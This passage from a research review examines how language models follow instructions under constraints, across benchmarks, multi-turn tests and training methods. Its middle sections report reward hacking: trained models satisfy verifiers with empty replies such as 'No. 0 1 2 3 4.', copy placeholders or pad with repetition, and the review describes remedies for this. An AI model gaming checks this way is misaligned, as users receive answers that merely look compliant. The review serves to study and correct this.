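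| Kutomanov | word replacements | correct replacements | GPT-4o mini scores 95% at 37–38 |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | words to include | per-constraint | best model of 2025 scores 68% at 500 |
| Arize | words to include | per-constraint | GPT-5.5 scores 99% at 5,000 |

GPT-5.5 appears twice, with limits that differ by a factor of several hundred. Much of the difference comes from the choice of measure. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words is missing 50, so it would fail under a rule that every word must appear.

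The constraints also differ greatly in difficulty. By the formula pᵏ, a model that meets 99% of constraints can be given about ten times as many as one that meets 90% and have the same chance of meeting them all. In Eliav's prompts with ten rules, half of the rules concern single words, and Claude Sonnet 5 met all ten in 94% of prompts. In Vasileva's prompts with ten constraints, GPT-5.5 met only 68% of the individual constraints.

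Kutomanov's main objection to the other tests is that their constraints all apply to the same text. A word count, a sentence count and a minimum number of words per sentence each reduce the number of answers that satisfy the other two. Each added constraint makes the task harder, for a person as well as for a model, and the results don't show how much of the decline in performance comes from the harder task and how much from the model losing track. In Kutomanov's test, replacing one word correctly never makes another replacement harder. But hardly any user wants a meaningless text with 38 words swapped, and the online shop can't use the capacity of 37 or 38 to decide how many conditions to set.

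There is no general answer to how many instructions a model can follow. A developer who wants a number has to choose constraints like those in the product, decide whether one violation makes the whole answer a failure, and allow enough tokens for a complete answer.

### The same request in ten versions

A user may also want the same condition met every time, however the prompt happens to put it. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to test this. It turns each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a set of ten closely related ones, and the model gets credit for a set only if it passes all ten. Their name for this measure is reliable@10. For a set of k prompts,

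reliable@k = 1 if all k answers pass, and 0 otherwise,

and the benchmark averages this over the sets. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy.

One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about the best way to get a good night's sleep. Its relatives come from three kinds of rewording:

- Rephrasing keeps the task and the limit but changes the wording, so the prompt asks for "a blog-style article" that "should be at least 400 words long".
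- Reconfiguration changes the constraint itself a little, for instance to around 450 words. If the constraint has nothing to adjust, as with a demand for JSON, the task changes instead.
- Distractor addition attaches a harmless further constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The program still checks only the original word limit.

GPT-5 scored about 78% on reliable@10, which is 18.3% lower than its IFEval score and the smallest drop among 46 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score dropped by 54.7%, and that of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, dropped by 61.8%. The ranking also changes. Gemma 3 27B ranks 17th on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10.

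The score had to drop, because passing all ten versions of a prompt is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 passed each version independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten in 66% of sets. It does better than that, so its failures tend to fall in the same sets, and for most of the original prompts, rewording doesn't change whether it passes. For the rest, one successful answer is weak evidence that the next user, who may word the request differently, will also get one.

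Some of the failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. A language model wrote the variants, and if only 1% of them were impossible to satisfy, a perfect model would still fail about 10% of the sets. Dong and colleagues used a second model to filter out flawed prompts. In a trial, it caught 898 of 900 prompts that they had deliberately given errors, though unplanned errors could be harder to spot.

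A smaller experiment gives a more puzzling result. It took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, using "at least", "at most" and "around" with each number. This produced 10,944 prompts for one model, Qwen3-8B. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of the answers fail. Difficulty can't explain these failures, because the new limit is slightly easier to meet. Any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the model must have written different answers in response to a trivial change. If it picks its words partly at random, some of these failures might also appear when the same prompt is run twice. Isolating the effect of the number would require that comparison.

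Dong and colleagues got their largest improvement by generating several answers and rejecting the bad ones. With this method, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the most reliable open model in their comparison. Retries helped less in Vasileva's experiments, where each prompt had more and harder constraints and models tended to repeat their failures.

### Constraints that have to last

A user who writes "keep every answer under 60 words" at the start of a conversation expects the limit to hold for the rest of it. Kutomanov reviews several tests of this. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns and eight languages, and its second and third turns each add a constraint while the earlier ones still apply. All 14 models got worse with every turn. The score of o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, fell from 0.877 in the first turn to 0.707 in the third. Models increasingly broke constraints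 they had met earlier. The decline combines the effects of a longer conversation and a longer list of constraints.

SEQUOR comes closer to separating them. It takes constraints from real conversations and tests whether models keep following them over 50 turns. With a single constraint, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. With several constraints from the start, it fell by more than 38%, and when they were added one after another, it fell by more than 40%. Replacing a constraint partway through brought accuracy back to its starting level, but it then fell faster than before.

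A judge model checks whether the answers in SEQUOR comply, and it wrongly rejects 11.5% of correct ones. A constant error rate wouldn't produce a decline, but if the judge makes more mistakes as conversations get longer, those mistakes could explain some or all of the 11% drop for a single constraint. The larger drops with several constraints are harder to explain this way.

MMMT-IF, an experiment with conversations about images, suggests that one cause of the loss is having to find the constraints in the earlier conversation. Up to six constraints on the form of the answer accumulate over as many as 20 turns, and a program checks each one. The share of constraints that models met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. When the researchers repeated all the active constraints at the end of the input, that share rose by 22.3 points on average.

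## Meeting the constraint without answering the request

When Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request from IFBench, it wrote a full explanation, which three judge models rated at an average of 9.33 out of ten. When they added the constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers, the whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The reply met the constraint, so the verifier passed it, but the judges' average rating fell to 2.00.

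An answer can pass a verifier and still be useless, like the 13-word answer about teenage sleep.

### The same requests with and without a constraint

Yoon and colleagues tested frontier models on IFBench requests with and without the constraints, measuring constraint satisfaction and response quality. Constraint satisfaction is IFBench's usual score, the share of prompts for which a program finds every constraint met under the loose rule. Response quality is the average mark from 1 to 10 given by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models judged only how well each answer served the request, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity.

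Every model in the comparison wrote good answers to the requests without constraints, so the tasks were not too hard. Adding the constraints lowered the quality of the answers, and it fell furthest in the models that met the most constraints. Artificial Analysis and several developers report only the constraint score for IFBench, so their results do not show this drop in quality.

Some of this pattern would appear even if every model did its best, because working around a constraint can lower the quality of an answer, and a model that ignores the constraint avoids that loss. But the constraint doesn't justify a response like "No. 0 1 2 3 4.", since a full explanation can easily contain five numbers.

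Models can also meet constraints superficially when a judge model does the checking. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked for news articles of about 500 words with 39 constraints each. GPT-5 Mini met 89.7% of the constraints in the articles but only 48.4% in summaries a quarter as long. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a 125-word summary can hardly keep 39 details.

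### Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning

If a verifier's verdict is also the reward in training, a model can learn to write answers that meet the constraint without answering the request. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers meant to encourage. Yoon and colleagues compared three Olmo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning. All three satisfied constraints more often afterward, but their response quality was lower.

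The developers' own results mostly agree. The table gives the percentages that Ettinger and colleagues report for IFBench and for the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The Think models, unlike the Instruct models, write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Model | IFBench before | IFBench after | AlpacaEval 2 before | AlpacaEval 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 34.4 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
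| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (same run, continued) | 34.4 | 68.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 36.3 | 39.7 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 28.3 | 41.6 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 29.3 | 32.3 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

Think 32B is the clearest case. When its training continued from 750 to 2,300 steps, its IFBench score rose 20 points and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell another five. Think 7B is an exception, since its win rate rose 1.5 points, but that gain is about the size of the usual variation between runs.

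The table doesn't isolate the effect of verifier rewards. Instruct 32B had the largest fall in win rate but one of the smallest gains on IFBench, which would be surprising if practice on constraints caused the fall. Fewer than a third of the Think models' training prompts had constraints that a program could check. The rest were maths, code, and chat that a judge model scored. A smaller experiment by Ettinger and colleagues isolates the verifier's effect better. When they trained a 7B model only on IFEval's constraints, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. When they used the full mixture of tasks, the IFEval score was similar and the AlpacaEval score stayed high. They credit the high AlpacaEval score to the judge's reward for well-formed chat answers.

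### Rewarding the answer as well as the constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen the problem in 2025, when they introduced IFBench. One of their training prompts is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The attached constraints require at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, four keywords and five uses of the word "interview". An over-trained model repeated the required words in bold and did none of the calculations. When GPT-4.1 judged answers against the request alone, it also scored the model higher before verifier training than after it.

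To limit this, they combined the verifier with a general preference reward model, whose score indicates how well the answer responds to the prompt. If V is the verifier reward and S the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7,
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less,
- V if V is 0 or less.

The reward model's average score was roughly seven, so a compliant answer gains extra reward if it scores above average and loses half a point if it doesn't.

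The combined reward largely preserved answer quality but gave up most of the progress on new constraints. Training on the verifier alone cut Tülu 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 21.3%, while training on the combined reward cut it to 31.6%. But the combined reward raised the model's IFBench score only from about 25% to 30%, compared with 44.6% for the verifier alone. The combined run lasted 1,100 steps, and the paper's runs typically lasted about 2,000, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

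In an example from *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a prompt asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and a model can satisfy the verifier by returning "<<title>>" itself. The paper's method rewards an answer only if it passes the constraint checks and a judge model finds that it does what the user wanted.

They measured hacking with trap prompts, which were kept out of the training reward and tempt a model to copy a placeholder, fill a list with dummy entries or repeat a letter to reach a required count. When program checks were the only reward, the share of trap prompts on which the model took the shortcut peaked at 66%. In their main result, the intent check reduced this share from 14.5% to 7.6%. Because these prompts were designed to invite shortcuts, the rates would probably be lower on ordinary prompts.

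### What a verifier reward leaves out

Both of these remedies need a second model to score answers during training. Yoon and colleagues looked for a signal in the model they already had, starting from Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y an answer. The best answer is the one with the highest probability given both x and c, which is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x).

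The denominator doesn't depend on the answer, so it can't affect which answer is best. Taking logarithms of the rest, the best answer is the y that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraint, and a verifier can supply it. The second is the probability of the answer given the same request without the constraint, which a verifier reward omits.

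If the verifier is always correct, p(c | y, x) is 1 for every answer that passes and 0 for every answer that fails. All passing answers then have the same first term, and only the second term can distinguish a good explanation from "No. 0 1 2 3 4." Training on the verifier alone rewards both equally, and the short reply is easier to get right.

The second term does fall in practice. Yoon and colleagues measured it as the average log-probability per token that the model from before training assigned to the answer when given only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from −1.50 to −5.91 after training on the verifier alone, so the probability of a typical token in its answers fell from about 22% to about 0.3%. The term also fell for the Olmo 3 models.

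### A bonus with a floor and a ceiling

Adding the missing term let the model exploit the reward in a different way. Repeated phrases are very easy to predict, so Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive answers. The average answer grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and quality fell even lower than with the verifier alone.

Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), therefore rewards only a range of likelihoods. Before training starts, the model writes one answer to each prompt with its constraints and one without them. The researchers calculate the average log-probability per token of both answers, given the request alone. The answer written with the constraints sets the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the answer written without them sets the upper bound, ℓ₁. During training, a new answer with value ℓ earns

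- the verifier reward alone if ℓ is below ℓ₀,
- the verifier reward plus 0.1 if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and the answer meets at least one constraint,
- nothing if ℓ is above ℓ₁.

Suppose the bounds for a prompt are −2.0 and −1.2. A full explanation with exactly five numbers might score −1.6 and receive a reward of 1.1. The reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4." might score −5 and receive 1, and a phrase repeated to fill the page might score −0.5 and receive 0. The reply with no explanation still receives most of the reward, but the training algorithm, GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt, so a difference of 0.1 can be enough to favor the full explanation.

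The lower bound withholds the bonus from answers that fit the request worse than the model's original attempt did. The upper bound is there because meeting a constraint shouldn't make an answer more predictable than one written freely. If it does, the model has probably started to repeat itself. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B with each version of the reward.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) | Length in tokens |
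|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier alone | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier plus likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

The ceiling is crude. If the untrained model answered the plain request again, the new answer would fall above ℓ₁ about half the time by chance, and even a good answer above ℓ₁ gets no credit. This seems to matter little in practice. The results hardly changed when Yoon and colleagues estimated each bound from eight answers and made the range a little narrower or wider.

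A stronger drift penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier version as in InstructGPT, did not achieve the same result. When the penalty was strong enough to fully preserve Qwen3-1.7B's response quality, training on the verifier raised the model's constraint satisfaction by less than a point.

### What CALIF keeps and what it gives up

Yoon and colleagues trained five set-ups on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, both with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. On average, training on the verifier alone raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 44.93% but lowered response quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised constraint satisfaction less, to 34.64%, with response quality at 4.59.

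So CALIF gave up more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. How much that matters depends on the quality of the extra passing answers. On prompts that a model had failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with the verifier alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. Verifier training also damaged answers that were already good. One prompt asks what a piece of code does and forbids using any word more than five times. Before training, the model passed with a clear explanation that scored 7. After verifier training, its whole answer was "config", which also passed but scored 1.

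The two averages don't show how many answers were both compliant and good. A model could score 35% and 4.6 by writing good, compliant answers to some prompts, or by writing good but noncompliant answers to some and compliant but poor answers to others. Counting the answers that pass the verifier and also reach a minimum mark would show how many were both.

CALIF also helped with constraints that need a judge. Yoon and colleagues compared each trained model with its untrained version on nine measures from AdvancedIF's single requests, FollowBench and ComplexBench, for a total of 45 comparisons. CALIF improved on the untrained version in 40 and verifier training in 14. The difference is large, even though the 45 results are not all independent because several measures overlap, such as FollowBench's three ways of scoring the same answers. Qwen3-1.7B met every criterion in 18.1% of the AdvancedIF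 prompts before training, 12.4% after verifier training and 19.3% after CALIF. Verifier training beat CALIF only on ComplexBench's format constraints, the type closest to its training data.

Training with rewards from a judge model usually produced higher-rated answers than CALIF. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, Qwen3-4B with reasoning scored 5.32 for quality and 41.0% for constraint satisfaction, compared with 4.95 and 43.3% with CALIF. The judge used the same instructions in training as in the final test, which probably helped the models trained on its rewards. CALIF's more certain advantage is that it doesn't require a second model.

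### Whether better answers were possible

These quality scores come from judge models that were given the request without the constraint. A judge may therefore mark an answer down for something the user asked for, such as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The judging criteria also include "depth", and verifier training made answers much shorter, which may have lowered their scores. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from how the test was set up.

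Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss, though, with much simpler constraints. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, they added bans on things like commas, bullet points or the word "the" to 40 ordinary questions. The models usually obeyed the bans, but ten evaluators, who didn't know which answers came from the constrained prompts, rated those answers 17% to 47% less comprehensive, depending on the model. For one of these models, a judge found a drop of only 3.5% when it marked answers one at a time, but 23% when it compared them side by side. Yoon and colleagues' main scores also come from marking answers one at a time, so they may miss smaller losses.

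The same experiment suggests that many of the poor answers were avoidable. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let three models answer freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the", the rewritten versions kept 59% to 96% of the original length. Answers written under the ban from the start were only 13% to 52% as long as the free answers. A longer answer isn't necessarily better, but the rewrites show that the bans didn't force the models to write such short answers.

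Other constraints make it hard to answer well. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, and a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. They checked IFBench by hand to exclude prompts where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both, but a prompt can pass this check even if the best recipe that meets the constraint is a bad one. Verifier training reduced quality most on IFBench's "words" constraints, which the untrained models also failed most often, and some of that loss may be unavoidable when a model follows these constraints.

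A loss of quality under a constraint doesn't prove reward hacking. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found this loss in all seven aligned models they tested, including a Mistral model from 2024, before verifier rewards were common. Base models showed no consistent loss. Ordinary alignment training may make good answers depend on a familiar format, so that a small ban disrupts the whole answer. Training with verifier rewards could then make this weakness worse.

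The controlled evidence that it does so comes from models with at most eight billion parameters, whose answers to IFBench prompts were mediocre to begin with. For frontier models, Yoon and colleagues could only compare finished models. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, both trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following, fit the pattern of satisfying constraints well but answering poorly, but they differ from their rivals in many ways besides this training. Nobody has yet published a test of CALIF on a model of frontier size.

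## Whether instruction following is separate from task skill

A model can write excellent answers and still do poorly on constraints, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it broke word limits far more often than the weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Such cases suggest that instruction following is an ability of its own. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Two abilities are distinct if one can change while the other stays the same.
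2. Instruction following and skill at the task come apart in this way.
3. The gap between them is not an artefact of the tests.
4. Scores on different kinds of constraint hang together well enough to count as one ability.

The first three would show that following instructions takes more than skill at the task. The fourth is also needed to show that the additional component is a single ability.

The first premise's standard of distinctness is easy to meet in one direction. A pupil can improve at addition without improving at long multiplication, because long multiplication requires other skills besides addition. The case for distinctness is stronger if each score can improve without the other, which psychologists call a double dissociation. But even that standard divides abilities very finely. A model can learn to avoid commas without learning to count words, so those would be distinct abilities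 too. Anyone who uses this standard to separate instruction following from task skill has to explain why it doesn't also divide instruction following into many separate abilities.

### Asking for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five aligned Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, the same inputs under two instructions. Under the standard instruction, the model must give the usual answer. Under the altered instruction, it must give an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's true sentiment (positive or negative), or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They used three datasets for each task and averaged every result over three wordings of the instruction.

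They compared every reply with the original correct answer, so a model that ignores the altered instruction still looks accurate. Their main measure, the Instruction-Following Failure Rate, counts only the questions that a model can answer:

failure rate = P(altered reply = y | standard reply = y) = N_both / N_standard.

Here y is the original correct answer, N_standard is the number of questions the model answers with y under the standard instruction, and N_both is the number it answers with y under both instructions.

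Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly. When told to choose a wrong option, it chooses the right one for 120 of those 160, so its failure rate is 120/160, or 75%. It may also choose the right option for 10 of the 40 questions it missed before. The failure rate excludes these 10 because the model apparently couldn't identify the right answers and may have chosen them in an attempt to follow the instruction.

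The table shows accuracy under the standard instruction and the failure rate, as percentages, for one dataset per task. RACE-Middle has reading questions for middle-school pupils, the sentiment set has short informal texts such as social-media comments, and MultiArith has arithmetic word problems.

| Parameters | RACE-Middle, accuracy | RACE-Middle, failure | Sentiment, accuracy | Sentiment, failure | MultiArith, accuracy | MultiArith, failure |
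|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.15 | 95.72 | 88.08 | 95.71 | 8.70 | 60.69 |
| 2 billion | 81.11 | 97.97 | 89.80 | 89.80 | 5.93 | 21.51 |
| 4 billion | 90.62 | 80.74 | 90.03 | 29.45 | 48.33 | 19.91 |
| 9 billion | 92.76 | 25.09 | 89.34 | 20.04 | 78.33 | 5.19 |
| 27 billion | 95.01 | 4.15 | 90.24 | 2.74 | 97.04 | 17.73 |

The sentiment results come closest to showing that instruction following is separate from task skill. Accuracy stays within about two points across the five models, while the failure rate falls from 95.71% to 2.74%. The smallest model can tell a happy comment from an angry one almost as well as the largest, but it keeps reporting the true sentiment when asked for the opposite.

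On RACE-Middle, task skill and instruction following both improve with model size, but over different size ranges. Between 4 and 9 billion parameters, accuracy rises by two points and the failure rate drops by 56 points.

MultiArith is an exception, because the largest model fails more often than the 9-billion-parameter one. The set has only 180 problems, and the largest model left about 31 answers undoubled, compared with seven for the 9-billion-parameter model. The two smallest models solved only about 16 and 11 of the problems, so their rates mean little.

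### Equal skill, unequal compliance

The gap also appears between models of different families. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) took multiple-choice questions and asked models to make a small change to the answer, such as printing it in capitals, adding one to it if it was a number, or sorting the wrong options. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B both scored 79% when they only had to give the letter of the correct option. With the extra instructions, Llama lost 41 points on average and Qwen lost 31. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, lost 29 points from 81%.

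Reasoning models show larger differences. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents MathIF, a set of 420 prompts that each combine a maths problem with one to three constraints, such as word limits, required keywords and bans on commas. The problems range from primary-school exercises to competition questions, and a program checks the constraints. Qwen3-14B, the best of 23 models at following the constraints, met all of them on only 50.7% of prompts. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-4B solved 65% and 68% of the problems when the constraints were removed, but they met every constraint on 15% and 44% of prompts.

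Among the 23 models Fu and colleagues compared, those that were better at maths usually followed instructions better too. The published scores give a correlation of 0.77 between solving the plain problems and meeting the constraints, which doesn't support the trade-off the researchers see between reasoning and obedience. They also cite the fact that few answers were both correct and compliant, but this would happen even without a trade-off. For example, Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints in 28% of prompts, so if the two were unrelated, only 9% of its answers would do both.

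A model can also do well on ordinary constraints and poorly on unusual ones. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, that ask for the opposite of what alignment training usually rewards. One asks for ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Others ask for deliberate typing errors, code without comments, or wrong answers to exactly five of ten easy questions. Judge models graded the answers. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on this test.

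One of the eight categories in *Inverse IFEval* seems closer to measuring general helpfulness than instruction following. It includes a question about how many televisions two workshops assemble, where the correct total is 1,520 but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good answer should point out that no option is right, even though the user never asks the model to check.

### Training that moves one score and not the other

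Comparing finished models does not show why they differ. Training the same model in two ways is more informative, and it can raise or lower the scores.

Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen models on maths alone, rewarding correct answers. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on worked solutions and then with rewards, its average maths score rose from 13.6% to 32.8%, but its all-pass rate on MathIF fell from 16.0% to 7.6% (from 67 prompts to 32). The other models started at 10% or below and lost less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B passed only five fewer prompts while its maths score nearly doubled. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with rewards alone, its all-pass rate fell only to 10.5% and its maths score rose to 28.4%. Adding a small reward for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer changed these figures to 14.5% and 24.8%. Maths can therefore improve while instruction following gets worse, though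 this may happen simply because the training didn't reward following instructions.

*Conifer* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows the opposite change. The researchers used GPT-4 to write about 13,600 conversations full of constraints, most of them arranged from easy to hard. They trained Mistral-7B on 53,000 ordinary conversations, with and without the constrained ones added.

| Test | Ordinary data | With Conifer |
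|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all-pass (loose) | 43.4 | 50.8 |
| FollowBench, average all-pass | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| InFoBench | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 11.6 | 12.5 |
| MT-Bench | 6.86 | 7.08 |
| MMLU | 59.43 | 58.88 |
| GSM8K | 35.41 | 37.53 |

The IFEval score rose by 7.4 points, or about 40 prompts, while the MMLU score, which measures knowledge, barely changed. Scores on the preference benchmarks rose only slightly, so those benchmarks alone would not have shown most of the improvement. Part of the difference could be due to the Conifer version being trained on about a quarter more conversations.

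Selecting training data for quality gives a weaker version of the same contrast. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a selected tenth of the WizardLM dataset. The resulting model scored higher on MMLU than one trained on the full dataset (64.90 versus 61.32), but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was lower (13.13% versus 14.75%). However, its MT-Bench score was higher, and with another dataset, selection raised both the MMLU score and the win rate. None of these benchmarks directly checks whether a model follows constraints, so the experiment can't show that data that improves knowledge fails to improve instruction following.

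Together, the experiments on maths training and on Conifer amount to a double dissociation, but they used small models with low scores. In most other comparisons, including the one across MathIF's 23 models, instruction following and task skill rise together.

### Whether the tests create the gap

Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one family of models, but other families behave similarly. Murthy and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 lost 68% of its original score with 8 billion parameters, 53% with 70 billion and 41% with 405 billion. In percentage points, the losses were 40, 41 and 34, so the improvement with size looks much smaller. A weak model has fewer points to lose, so it looks worse when the loss is measured as a share of its original score and better when it is measured in points.

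A more serious objection is that the Qwen models had little room to reason before answering. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina compared the probabilities of the permitted answers at the first token, so the models couldn't write out any steps first. They also turned off the models' reasoning mode for every task. To choose a wrong option reliably, a model had to work out which option was right and reject it in a single step. People also make mistakes when they have to quickly name the colour a word is printed in instead of reading the word, and we don't take those mistakes as evidence that they can't follow instructions.

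Reasoning helps with requests of this kind. On the English prompts in *Inverse IFEval* that ask for deliberately wrong answers, Qwen3-235B scored 21.9% in its ordinary version and 58.4% in its reasoning version. In MathIF, by contrast, training in reasoning made constraint following worse, but that training covered only maths, while Qwen3's developers prepared both versions for general use. Reasoning can help a model keep an unusual request in mind, though the model can also lose track of the request during a long calculation.

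The wording of the instruction also matters. On a set of sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three wordings. With that much variation, one wording must have brought the rate below 10% while another left it above 80%. This model can reverse its answer, but whether it does depends on how the user asks. The smallest and largest models varied much less on this set.

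A model that picked at random among four options would choose the right one a quarter of the time, so the failure rate of 25.09% on RACE-Middle is about what a confused model would produce by guessing. Guessing can't explain the rates near 96% and 4%.

The doubling task is also flawed because only the undoubled answer counts as a failure. If the answer to a problem is 24, the model should return 48, but a model that tries to double the number and writes 46 also counts as having followed the instruction. So does one that gets the original problem wrong. Models that are bad at arithmetic can therefore appear to follow the instruction. This may partly explain why the failure rate on MultiArith rises for the largest model, which makes fewer mistakes. Checking for 48 directly would separate correct doublings from mistakes.

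Murthy and colleagues designed their test to separate knowledge errors from instruction errors. Suppose the right answer is "Paris", a wrong option is "Rome", and the instruction is to print the answer in capitals. "ROME" shows a knowledge error, "Paris" an instruction error, and "Rome" both. Their program can sort about 80% of errors this way. They also included instructions that should leave the answer unchanged, such as adding one to an answer that isn't a number. Even these lowered scores by 5% to 30%.

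### Disobedience or poor counting

Some failures occur because the model lacks a skill that the constraint requires. A model that writes 66 words when the limit is 60 may have tried to comply and lost count. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, answers became accurate when an outside program supplied the count, so much of the original failure was poor counting. Spelling an answer backwards, one of the changes that Murthy and colleagues asked for, is also hard for a model that reads tokens rather than letters, even when the instruction is clear.

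How far an answer misses the word limit can suggest whether the model tried to follow it. An answer of 66 words suggests an attempt, while one of 300 words suggests that the limit had little influence.

Fu and colleagues stopped models at the end of their reasoning and showed them the constraint again before they answered. Qwen3-32B's all-pass rate rose from 43.8% to 59.3%. The reminder can't have changed its ability to count or avoid commas, so in many of the prompts it had failed, it had the skill but didn't use it. The reminder also lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%, and that of a small DeepSeek model from 31.7% to 22.4%. The researchers call this drop modest, but the small model lost almost a third of its correct answers.

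Longer reasoning had the opposite effect to a reminder. When Fu and colleagues made that small model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, it met fewer constraints the longer it continued. They found a similar pattern when they limited the length of its reasoning during further training. With a limit of 8,000 tokens rather than about 1,000, its all-pass rate was lower (14.3% compared with 19.1%), but its average maths score was higher (39.8% compared with 28.7%).

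So most of the objections don't eliminate the gap, though they do make it smaller. Some of what the tests count as failures to follow instructions comes from missing skill, awkward wording or too little space for reasoning. The remaining failures, on instructions that a model interprets correctly and has the skill to carry out, are the best evidence for a separate ability.

### Looking for a common factor

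If instruction following is one ability, models that follow one kind of constraint well should also follow other kinds well, beyond what their general strength would predict. Researchers usually test this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain why some scores rise and fall together.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied it to more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks, including IFEval. In the version they preferred, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

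P(correct) = logistic(a · g + c · s − b),

where g is the model's general ability, s is an ability specific to the benchmark, b is the difficulty of the question, and a and c are the weights of the two abilities for that question.

General ability rose strongly and reliably with the number of parameters. The part of performance specific to IFEval showed no significant effect of size after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the models. It depended heavily on tuning, rising by 1.82 on the statistical model's scale for submissions labelled as using a chat template or instruction tuning. Larger models still score higher on IFEval because its prompts also draw on general ability. The analysis suggests only that the part specific to IFEval comes from training choices.

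The same label was associated with a decrease of 1.03 in the part specific to MuSR, a test of "soft" reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Hardy and colleagues suggest that techniques that improve instruction following may weaken this type of reasoning.

These are correlations between models that different people built for different purposes. Many submissions are variants of the same few base models, and developers who tune for instructions may make other choices that lower MuSR scores. The labels are also hard to interpret. Submissions marked as chat models, a category that overlaps with the first, had lower IFEval-specific scores and higher MuSR-specific ones. The MuSR estimate was also less reliable than the IFEval estimate. To establish a trade-off, someone would have to train the same model with and without instruction data and compare how well the two versions reason.

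The analysis also can't show that instruction following is separate from general ability, because its preferred version assumes that g and s are uncorrelated. Because IFEval is the only one of the six tests that measures instruction following, its specific factor could reflect a general ability to follow instructions, practice on IFEval's 25 types of constraint, or something about the format of its prompts. Testing the fourth premise would require running the same models on several constraint benchmarks.

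The eight categories of *Inverse IFEval* allow a rough check of whether models have a single ability to override habits. Across the 22 models' English scores, the correlation is 0.87 between making deliberate typing errors and following an instruction that changes partway through, but 0.01 between writing code without comments and giving deliberately wrong answers. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 82.9% on the code and 30.8% on the wrong answers, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.1% and 73.1%. The high correlation may come from differences in the models' general ability, and the low one partly from the narrow range of the code scores. Even so, a single ability to override habits should have produced some correlation between the code and wrong-answer scores.

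### One ability or a bundle of skills

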